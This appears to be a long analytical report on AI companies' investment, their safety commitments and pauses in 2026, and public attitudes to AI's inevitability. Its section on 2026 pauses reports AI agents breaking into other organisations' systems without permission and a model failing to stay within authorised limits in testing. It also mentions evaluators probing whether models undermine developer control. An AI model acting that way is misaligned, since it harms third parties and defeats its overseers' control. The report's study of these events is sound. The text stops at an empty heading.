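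The cloud companies' results also support this explanation. Google's cloud revenue rose by 82 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). In the third quarter it more than doubled, and Microsoft's Azure business grew by 48 per cent. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that "we still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Customers had also signed contracts for years ahead. A year earlier, Amazon's cloud business already had a backlog of $200 billion and Google's had $155 billion (S&P Global, 2025). Companies with more demand than they can supply would build more data centres even if nobody had heard of AGI.

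All four also told investors after their second-quarter results that they commit early to land, buildings and power but order chips only a few months before they need them, when they can see the demand, according to the investment newsletter UncoverAlpha. Chips are most of the cost, so a company that waits to order them is responding more to customer demand than to a story about AGI. But Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments by the end of September 2026, so it can't be waiting to see demand before every purchase.

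The best evidence against a winner-take-all motive may be that competitors rent computers to each other. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic will spend $111 billion on Google's cloud, $110 billion on Amazon's and $31 billion on Microsoft's. Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has agreed to rent Anthropic up to $120.5 billion of computing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. If these companies' leaders were sure that the first to reach AGI would take everything, they would be unlikely to help a rival get there. Google's deal is weaker evidence because Google owns a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion and would share in its success.

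### Where demand depends on belief

Demand is partly tied to the story, however, because AI companies are among the cloud companies' largest customers and order according to their own forecasts. If investors fund Anthropic because they believe in AGI, and Anthropic spends the money on computing from Google, that spending appears in Google's accounts as customer demand.

Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, so the commitments equal about thirteen years of sales at that rate. Anthropic can probably get out of some of them, but at least $417 billion is locked in, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*.

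Spending even the larger sum doesn't require much faith in AGI. Spread evenly over ten years, it would be about $90 billion a year, a third more than Anthropic would earn annually at its third-quarter rate. A company that grew 47 per cent in that quarter alone could expect to earn that much by selling ordinary AI services, although it would also have to cover its other costs.

OpenAI's commitments at the end of 2025 are harder to explain by demand from existing customers. It had agreed to spend $1.4 trillion on computing, 70 times its annualized revenue at the time, and it forecast an operating loss of $74 billion for 2028. Sam Altman expected annual revenue in the "hundreds of billions" by 2030, which would make the plan affordable. Such growth would require AI that is far more useful than it was in 2025, but not necessarily AGI.

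Meta is the clearest case of spending that customer demand does not explain. It plans to spend almost twice as much in 2026 as in 2025, but Evans (2026) points out that it has no cloud business selling to other companies, so it has to earn the money back from its own products. Its shares fell by 10 per cent in the spring when it raised its spending plans. Better AI can improve its advertising, and the company told investors in October that its Muse model would become profitable once it had cut costs and gained enough customers. But Zuckerberg had cited superintelligence as a reason to overbuild before Meta planned its 2026 spending, and he repeated this reason to shareholders, who might well have preferred to receive the cash. The belief that superintelligence is possible and that being late would be disastrous therefore probably increased Meta's spending, though nobody outside the company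 can tell by how much.

Spending on training new models is harder to judge. Raghuram Rajan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago and a former head of India's central bank, asked in Mint in 2026 why companies use so much computing to develop models that few customers can use fully. He thinks one reason is a common belief that the first company with a fully self-improving model will stay ahead permanently. He finds this unlikely, because different companies keep taking the lead, they can hire one another's staff, and a winner might be ahead by only a month or two.

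Rajan's doubts about the prize are reasonable, but companies also have an ordinary commercial motive for training new models. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old. A company that stopped training would soon lose customers to its competitors. Whether a race to AGI influences this spending is therefore unproven.

### What Anthropic told its shareholders

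Before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it had to publish a prospectus describing its business and its risks. Although the prospectus was part of selling those shares, it is a better source than an executive's essay because shareholders can sue if it is misleading.

The draft that reporters saw in September described a future "Powerful AI" that "can exceed top human experts across nearly all cognitive domains", which comes close to this report's definition of superintelligence. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic's IPO pitch embraces AI's promise and peril*, the company also claimed to offer "potentially decisive influence over a broad range of human undertakings". Mowshowitz concluded from the public version that Anthropic's main plan was to "close the loop" by having AI improve AI, and that it expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to do so. Shareholders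 were therefore investing in a race against those rivals as well as in a software business.

But Anthropic also warned them that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow". If competing models become very similar, nobody keeps a decisive lead, and prices fall. The company wrote that its safety measures could slow its progress compared with less careful competitors, and that "we do not expect our revenue will continue to grow at comparable rates", as International Business Times reported in *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Companies list almost every danger they can think of in a prospectus so that nobody can later say they weren't told, so these warnings do not show that Anthropic had stopped believing in a decisive lead. But an investor who read the whole document would have found arguments on both sides.

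Anthropic's shares sold for $83 each, above the range the company had set, and raised $81.3 billion. *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) calls this a record. The shares closed at just over $97 on the first day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). At the sale price, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares it may have to issue. That was 22 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. A buyer who expected several more years of fast growth could pay that without believing in Powerful AI, so the price isn't evidence of what buyers believed. Nvidia, Broadcom and four other companies also bought $26 billion of shares privately. Nvidia makes chips that Anthropic depends on for computing, so it had a reason to invest whatever it thought about AGI.

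### When investors lost confidence

If belief in AI's future drives spending, spending should fall when that belief weakens. Investors became more doubtful in the autumn of 2026. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the four largest spenders lost nearly $900 billion in market value after publishing their results in October. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 per cent on its worst trading day ever, and Amazon's fell about 7 per cent.

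The companies hardly changed their plans for 2026, and they expected to spend more in 2027. They announced those plans along with the results that caused the shares to fall, so this does not show that they ignored investors. Their plans for 2027 will be a better test of whether they respond to investors, though a cut could have other causes, such as late deliveries or local opposition to data centres. The fall in confidence was not clearly about AGI, since Alphabet's investors were also worried about slow growth in its search business.

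Investors' opinions may matter more from now on, because the companies building data centres have less cash of their own. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more than they took in during the third quarter, whereas a year earlier they had $36.4 billion left over. Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling securities and Meta $95 billion. Companies that need outside money have to persuade investors that the data centres will be profitable, while those building with their own profits can ignore sceptics for years.

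### Promises that are hard to test

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that AGI can keep attracting money because its promises are distant and vague. Ordinary hype offers a short window of opportunity and often ends in disappointment. "Deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some undefined date, so investors can't easily check whether the promise is failing. They don't know exactly what AGI is, what it will be used for, when it will arrive or how much it will be worth.

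A vague promise is also easier to maintain after a failure. If a company promises a better form of insulin and the drug does not work, patients and doctors find out. But a company that promises AGI can respond to a disappointing model by changing the definition, moving the date or describing the model as a step on the way. Belsunces Gonçalves adds that this kind of promise suits venture capitalists, who fund risky young companies. They expect most of their investments to fail, so they can accept a small chance of a huge return, as in the data-centre bet.

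The paper explains how belief in AGI could survive years of missed forecasts, but it is theoretical and does not measure how much money the promises attracted or what investors would have done without them. Its argument is also less persuasive now that AI companies sell so much. Anthropic has to report its revenue every quarter, so shareholders can test a large part of its promise, though not the part about AGI.

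To measure the story's effect, an economist could count how often executives at many companies mention AGI or a race, then check whether those companies later invest more than their orders and revenue would predict. She could also look at share prices in the hours after such statements. She would have to account for the fact that executives may talk about AGI because they have already decided to spend. Fitzgerald's count covers too few companies for this analysis, and Meta is only one case.

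Moore's law shows that a specific forecast can influence a whole industry. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. In 1975 he changed this to every two years. Chip makers and their suppliers came to plan by his forecast, and from the 1990s they published shared roadmaps of what they would need and when. A supplier could spend years developing a machine for chips that nobody could make yet, because it expected the other suppliers to be ready at the same time. Even a company that doubted the forecast had to keep up with competitors who were following it.

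Moore's law was thus partly a self-fulfilling prophecy, but it also depended on physics and customers. Engineers could keep making components smaller, and sales of each generation of chips helped pay for the next. In 2015 Intel said its doubling time had lengthened to about two and a half years, although it had good reason to want the old pace to continue.

Companies that build data centres need a similar kind of coordination, since power stations and chip factories take years to build. But they need to forecast demand for computing, which is different from forecasting AGI. Demand could justify the data centres even if AGI never arrives. AGI could also arrive but need much less computing than its builders expected, in which case Zuckerberg would have misspent a couple of hundred billion dollars despite being right about superintelligence.

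## Has the race weakened safety commitments?

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk. The institute described the companies as "locked in an out-of-control race", according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the request did not cover products already on the market or AI research as a whole.

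### The pause nobody took

None of the leading companies agreed to pause. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, objected that a pause would simply benefit China. Six months after the letter, Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised it, told The Guardian (2023) that executives had carried on because they were locked in a "race to the bottom". He added that he had never expected the letter to stop them.

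But the letter had called for a pause that included every important developer and that outsiders could verify, and for governments to impose one if the companies would not. Anyone who refused because rivals would carry on was therefore rejecting a pause that the letter had not proposed. Pausing might not have required OpenAI to give up much, either, since Sam Altman said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not begin for some time.

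Dario Amodei gives a reason for not pausing in 2023 that is unrelated to competition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause "made little sense back then" because companies would not have known what to do with the time. Models were too weak to deceive people much or to act coherently on their own, and he compares studying them for those dangers to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He wrote this three years later, as the head of a company that would have had to stop. Still, an executive who believed this in 2023 would have refused to pause even if every rival had agreed, so the race does not fully explain the refusal.

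By March 2024 Google and Anthropic had both released models about as capable as GPT-4. Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, credits the letter with starting a worldwide debate about a halt, though he works for the institute that published it. Meanwhile, companies had begun promising to stop later if their models became dangerous enough.

### What the companies promised, and what they changed

Anthropic made the first such promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which set precautions for each level of dangerous capability. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate precautions in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

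OpenAI loosened a similar policy in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how it prepares for AI that could cause severe harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. In a post about the changes, OpenAI wrote that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

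Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause. OpenAI's reasoning is sensible for some dangers, since its safeguards protect hardly anyone if a rival offers the same dangerous capability without them. The reasoning does not work for loss of control, because a second system that might escape adds to the danger from the first. The clause also leaves OpenAI to judge both its rivals' safeguards and its own. But it only permits OpenAI to lower its requirements, and does not by itself mean that OpenAI has lowered them.

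Anthropic went further in February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry list is more demanding, and Anthropic said "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. It admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore gave up its promise because of what it expected rivals to do.

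It still promises to delay its work in some circumstances:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To match or exceed their precautions, and to delay until it can |
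| A competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost or less | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

These promises do not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). So Anthropic makes no promise to delay in the situation it is most likely to face.

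In a post defending the change, Anthropic (2026) said the old thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. It also said that governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and that one company might be unable to take some of the precautions future models would need on its own. The post cites a RAND report that calls it "currently not possible" to protect a model's files against the world's most capable hackers.

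Anthropic pointed out that it could have technically kept its promise by defining future precautions so loosely that they were easy to meet. It chose instead to admit the problem, and it added requirements to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and, in some cases, let outside experts review it.

This defence is candid, but the old policy would have required Anthropic to stop if it could not take a necessary precaution, and Anthropic changed that rule before it had to follow it. Earlier versions had warned that the company might do this if other developers did not adopt similar rules, so it did not strictly break its word. Still, the policy gave the public little protection if Anthropic could withdraw the promise when it became too burdensome to keep.

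Anthropic very probably weakened its promise partly because it expected rivals to carry on. Its other reasons do not explain the change on their own, since a company with no competitors could have waited years for security to improve. It is harder to tell whether Anthropic feared what a careless rival would do with powerful AI or feared losing customers to that rival, because a long pause would have risked both.

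### Testing time and safety teams

In April 2025, The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, which it had spent about six months making safer before release. Shorter reviews are not always worse, since OpenAI had automated many of its tests and could run them faster, but automated tests find only the faults that somebody thought to look for. Fortune reported that OpenAI had also stopped requiring tests of whether its models could spread disinformation and made considering that risk voluntary.

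The best-known evidence about staffing also comes from OpenAI. In July 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control superintelligence. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Ordinary commercial competition would explain his complaint at least as well as a race to AGI, and OpenAI continued to employ other safety researchers. Figures for safety staff at every frontier developer over several years would be much better evidence than the history of one team.

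### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. According to Axios, OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said the same month that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

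After another incident in September, OpenAI said it would pause all other work, including training and testing, in which its most capable models used outside tools, according to the Associated Press. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

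A frontier developer can stop some of its work without waiting for its rivals. OpenAI held back a model while Anthropic was selling a new one, Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September. But the companies stopped only after something had gone wrong, and mostly to repair it, so these pauses did not amount to a decision to limit AI development.

### Slowing down together

In his 12 September essay, Amodei wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He linked to *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement from that summer calling for ways to slow automated AI development.

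He said that two things had changed his mind. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its own successors. He also feared that agents with the same faults as OpenAI's, but greater abilities, could do catastrophic damage. Researchers could learn a great deal about such faults from current models, so he thought an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger.

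Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier developer would let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. Democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The second may break competition law, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei wanted limited exemptions for cooperation on safety.

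Altman replied that he agreed and that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk also supported Amodei but said research was unlikely to slow down, though companies could choose not to release what they had developed. President Trump rejected the idea.

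Companies that had refused to promise to slow down alone were now saying that they would slow down together. Players in an assurance game behave this way, and Anthropic's promise to match competitors that had contained the risk follows the same logic. But a company that never intended to slow down could say the same thing, since it would lose nothing while others refused. In June 2026, Anthropic pledged to slow down if every rival did, and *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, called this "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will".

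Mark Zuckerberg suggested on 15 September that the whole industry did not need to slow down, and noted that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. He is right that companies do not need an agreement if they will reliably delay dangerous models on their own. But Meta's delay is weak evidence of what a company would do if it risked losing first place, because Meta was behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

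It is also unclear how far Amodei would slow AI development even if everyone else did the same. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. Only the first of these reasons depends on rivals. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone, and presumes that he would not. If Mowshowitz is right, ending the race would remove one of Amodei's reasons for continuing but would not be enough to make him stop.

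### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators are the best test of whether the companies meant what they said in September, because no company will slow down for long unless it can check that the others have. Anthropic and OpenAI both first sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, according to Reuters. Anthropic then became more flexible. On 15 October it announced that six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had office space, company computers and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

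CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms of METR's access. METR can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can remove narrowly defined information, and METR may publicly question the removals. Another evaluator, SecureBio, has much less access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic also chooses the evaluators, so one that expected to lose its access might soften its criticism.

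OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November, but they are shorter or narrower than Altman's pledge implied. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, with limits on what they can see, to find out whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for faults such as deception. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers analyse models during training, and METR will study the largest reinforcement learning run.

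Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad that OpenAI embedded evaluators at all but says the agreements do not meet Altman's commitment to give them access like an employee's. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord of 29 September and did not mention Altman's commitment. He is right that they fall short of it, although a first set of short projects could still lead to permanent access. In later commentary, he wrote that neither company was giving outsiders everything it had promised, because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect.

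### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 5 November METR published an assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, which it had begun before the company agreed to embedded evaluators. METR estimated that the models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the increase in speed came from AI's help. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's finding that the company appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

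Most of that year came before Amodei's essay, so the finding does not show that Anthropic ignored his advice. But it does show how much a slowdown would have to offset. If Anthropic worked at twice its old speed but stopped completely for six weeks each year, it would still make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as before (2 × 46/52).

Anthropic removed many details from METR's report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. His concern about helping rivals is reasonable, but it means competition can also limit what the public learns from evaluators.

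Anthropic did slow down slightly on its own. On 30 November, Amodei announced in his second essay that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models. He said no safety or security incident had caused the delay, and that it had allowed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

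Anthropic also adopted a policy of waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. It may use the model for safety research during that time. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Häggström (2026) calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He compares Amodei's proposal to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. If six more generations of models will bring AI to a dangerous level, as Häggström supposes, waiting 14 days after each would add 84 days. The proposed law would add 360 to 540 days, which is much closer to the extra year or two that Amodei said was needed. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because older models and human researchers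 could keep working during each wait.

The newsletter Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, since only the company knew when training was supposed to begin. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. These criticisms are fair, but Anthropic had told investors in its prospectus that it was delaying a new model by more than a month, and it could face legal trouble if that was false. Tech Trenches therefore accepts that something probably was delayed.

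### Why the companies moved

Incidents best explain the summer's pauses. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped particular kinds of work within weeks of discovering what their agents had done, although they were competing just as hard as before. Amodei says incidents also contributed to his September essay, but Anthropic denies that an incident caused its November delay.

Legal and political pressure probably mattered more to OpenAI. It tied its agreements with evaluators to the White House accord, a voluntary promise it had made alongside the president. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI probably began negotiating with the evaluators before the lawsuit, but its agents had already broken into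 other organisations' systems, so it could have been expecting legal trouble for months.

Anthropic had a reputation to protect before it sold shares to the public in November. Amodei published his first essay four days after Jacob Coxon's resignation made the company's safety record a national story. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some people read the essay as marketing for the share sale. Tech Trenches observes that the same delay was a risk to investors in October and a sign of leadership after the sale. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent on the morning of the second essay, but index funds also had to buy them that day, so the rise does not show that investors liked the delay.

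A good reputation can also be part of an honest strategy. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, so that those companies will copy the practices. If they do, competition for staff can strengthen safety commitments as well as weaken them.

He also seems to have changed his mind about whether slowing down would help. His explanation is plausible, because models did become much more capable of acting on their own between 2023 and 2026. But he did not change his view of the race. In November he still thought a pause would let authoritarian states build AI first, yet he delayed Anthropic's next model by six weeks. His belief in the race did not rule out a short delay, though it remained part of his case against stopping.

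Critics of a joint slowdown think it would mainly benefit the companies proposing it. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued, like David Sacks, that such rules would protect established companies from newcomers, Freedom Bunker reported. Global Times similarly called Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance, as Alberto recounts. The accusation by Global Times has some support, since Amodei wants to slow down without losing the American lead and to keep advanced chips from China.

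Whether safety rules would help the leading AI companies depends on how legislators write them. Anthropic's waiting period applies only to models that advance the frontier. A law written the same way would slow the leaders and let a company six months behind catch up. Compulsory audits and risk reports could instead favor large companies, which can more easily afford the lawyers and staff they require.

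## Does being told that AI is inevitable make the public accept it?

People who hear that nobody can stop AI might come to like it, might keep disliking it but stop objecting, or might object more loudly. Psychologists have studied reactions like these for decades, though mostly to elections, tuition fees and local bans.

### Learning to like what seems likely

In the week before the American presidential election of November 2000, Kay, Jimenez and Jost surveyed 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University (*Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, 2002). Each person read one of five forecasts, which ranged from a clear win for Al Gore to a clear win for George W. Bush. The forecasts were said to come from experts who had predicted the last four elections to within 1 per cent. People then rated how desirable each man's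 presidency would be, from 1 to 9.

Republicans rated a Gore presidency as more desirable when it seemed more likely, and Democrats rated it as less desirable when it seemed less likely. Democrats also rated a Bush presidency as more desirable as his chances improved, but the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.07). People who supported neither party did not change their ratings, perhaps because they cared less about who won.

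The forecast mattered much less than party did. Partial eta squared, a measure of effect size that runs from 0 to 1, works out at about 0.04 for the forecast's effect on ratings of Bush and 0.42 for party's. Republicans who expected Gore to win disliked the idea only a little less than other Republicans did.

In a second study, the researchers told 203 Stanford students there was a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of a large or small change in their tuition fees. Students found a large rise less objectionable when it seemed more likely, and a large cut less attractive when it seemed unlikely. The likelihood of a small change had no such effect. Students much preferred cuts to rises, however likely either seemed. If people react to AI in the same way, a confident forecast might make opponents slightly less hostile without turning them into supporters.

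In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), the psychologist Kristin Laurin compared people's views just before and just after three expected changes happened. Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable* gives her sample sizes.

| Event | People surveyed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco bans plastic water bottles, 2014 | 29 before, 50 after | More favourable views of the ban afterwards |
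| Ontario bans smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, 2015 | 127 smokers before, 121 after | Afterwards, smokers said they had done less of their smoking in those places than they had first reported |
| Donald Trump becomes president, 2017 | 621 Americans, three times | People were nearly twice as likely to become more positive about him as more negative |

The water-bottle study was tiny, and different people answered before and after the ban. The Trump study is better evidence, because Laurin questioned the same people each time and registered her plans in advance. Views of Trump improved even among people who thought he had performed badly at his inauguration, so the change was probably not just a response to something he did well. But the whole country went through the inauguration at once, so she had no comparison group.

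Laurin concluded that polls overestimate how much opposition a new policy will face once it takes effect, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* (2018). If she is right, people may object to AGI less after it arrives than they now say they will. But the attitudes she measured improved when a change took effect, and AGI has not arrived. An executive's claim that AGI is coming more closely resembles the forecasts Kay and colleagues used, which had small effects.

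People adjust more to some changes than to others. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes that support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court decided Roe v. Wade, but views shifted less after the court legalised same-sex marriage.

Kay and colleagues drew partly on cognitive dissonance, the theory that people change their attitudes to fit what they have done. In the classic version of the theory, people do this mainly when they have acted by choice. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* describes a large test of that claim. Students who wrote an essay in favour of higher tuition fees were more likely to change their minds than students who wrote about something neutral, but having a choice about writing it made no difference. This result is a problem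 for the classic theory, but less of one for Kay and colleagues, who studied outcomes that people had not chosen.

### When people push back

Reactance is the tendency to resist a threat to one's freedom. In an early experiment by Jack Brehm and his colleagues, people rated a record much more highly after learning that they could not choose it as a gift, which seems to be the opposite of devaluing what one can't have.

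Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, studied when people resist a restriction and when they talk themselves into accepting it. They told 76 undergraduates that lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. Some of the students then read that their government would definitely lower the limits. Others read that it would lower them if most officials voted for the change, which was likely. A comparison group read nothing about the government's plans.

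Among students who drove often, those who thought the new limits were certain liked them more than the comparison group did, while those who thought the limits were only likely liked them less. The effects were similar in size (standardised coefficients of 0.41 and −0.40). Students who seldom drove showed neither effect.

The researchers found the same pattern when they told 258 Americans about a ban on using a phone while driving. Even a "quite small" chance that officials would reject the ban made people attach more importance to phoning while driving. People who read about a ban in India did not react. Each of the eight groups had only about 32 people, so the direction of the results is more reliable than their size.

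On this evidence, believing that something is inevitable makes people more accepting of it only if they are completely certain. Such certainty about AGI is hard to create while members of Congress propose banning superintelligence and Meta's own head of AI says the industry's path is not inevitable. A company that tells the public AGI is almost certain could even provoke more resistance than one that does not mention it.

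The two sets of findings are hard to reconcile, although Kay worked on both. The Stanford students accepted a large tuition rise more readily when it was 80 per cent likely, which is still short of certain. One possible explanation is that people resist when they think they can still change the outcome. University trustees set tuition fees without asking students, whereas officials who have yet to vote on a speed limit might listen to drivers. But this explanation fits the election study less well, because partisans adjusted their views of the candidates while they could still vote.

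Laurin and colleagues also accept that people might find some changes too sudden or abhorrent to rationalise, even if those changes were certain. Their example is a government that announces it will arrange all marriages. Many people would probably put losing control of a superintelligence in the same category, though they might feel differently about an AI system that did their tax return.

### How wording changes views of AI

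The FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that studies how to communicate about social issues, tested 32 short messages about AI on 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023. Each participant read one message for at least 30 seconds and then answered questions, while a control group read nothing. The institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) prints the messages, which were mostly about bias and who is responsible for preventing harm.

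Two of the messages are relevant to technological determinism because they explained that people design AI, choose its data and interpret its results. They reduced agreement with the idea that AI does not need humans by about 4 and 6 per cent. Someone who thinks AI runs itself may see little point in regulating it, so correcting this mistake could make her less resigned. But a person can know that engineers build AI and still think nobody can stop them from doing so.

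Another message, that AI had become "a regular part of how we live", was closer to an inevitability narrative. But it ended with a call for readers to make sure that AI did no harm, so responses to it could not show how people react to a claim of inevitability alone.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested how much a message about AI can change support for regulating it. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read that AI helps the environment, to read that it harms the environment, or to read nothing. Participants answered most questions on scales from −100 to 100.

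| Outcome | Change after the positive message | Change after the negative message |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will help the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| Intention to use AI in future | −0.6 | −9.3 |

Both messages changed people's beliefs about AI and the environment far more than their support for regulation. The paper's summary says that the positive message lowered this support, but the result was not significant at the usual 5 per cent level (p = 0.069). The negative message raised it significantly (p = 0.027). Both p-values come from one-sided tests, which count only evidence in the direction the researchers predicted. A two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.054 for the negative message, just above the 5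 per cent threshold.

Support for regulation was already fairly high, at 42 in the group that read nothing. If a direct message about harm moves it by only about five points, one sentence about inevitability would probably not move it much further. But people hear claims about AI many times over several years, and no experiment with a single short text can measure the effect of that repetition.

Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* comes closer to testing the race narrative. In December 2025 the pollsters, who work mainly for progressive groups, surveyed 1,000 registered voters. They presented an argument for building more data centres to create jobs, boost the economy and "stay competitive with countries like China", along with two replies. A reply that favoured building them while protecting consumers and making technology companies pay their share led the argument by 44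 points. A reply that called for slowing or stopping construction led it by only 4.

The pollsters did not test the same argument without the mention of China, so they could not tell how much difference it made. The result does suggest that mentioning China was not enough to persuade most voters to support building AI without restrictions, and that many voters who want to control AI's growth are less willing to halt it.

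### An experiment on inevitability

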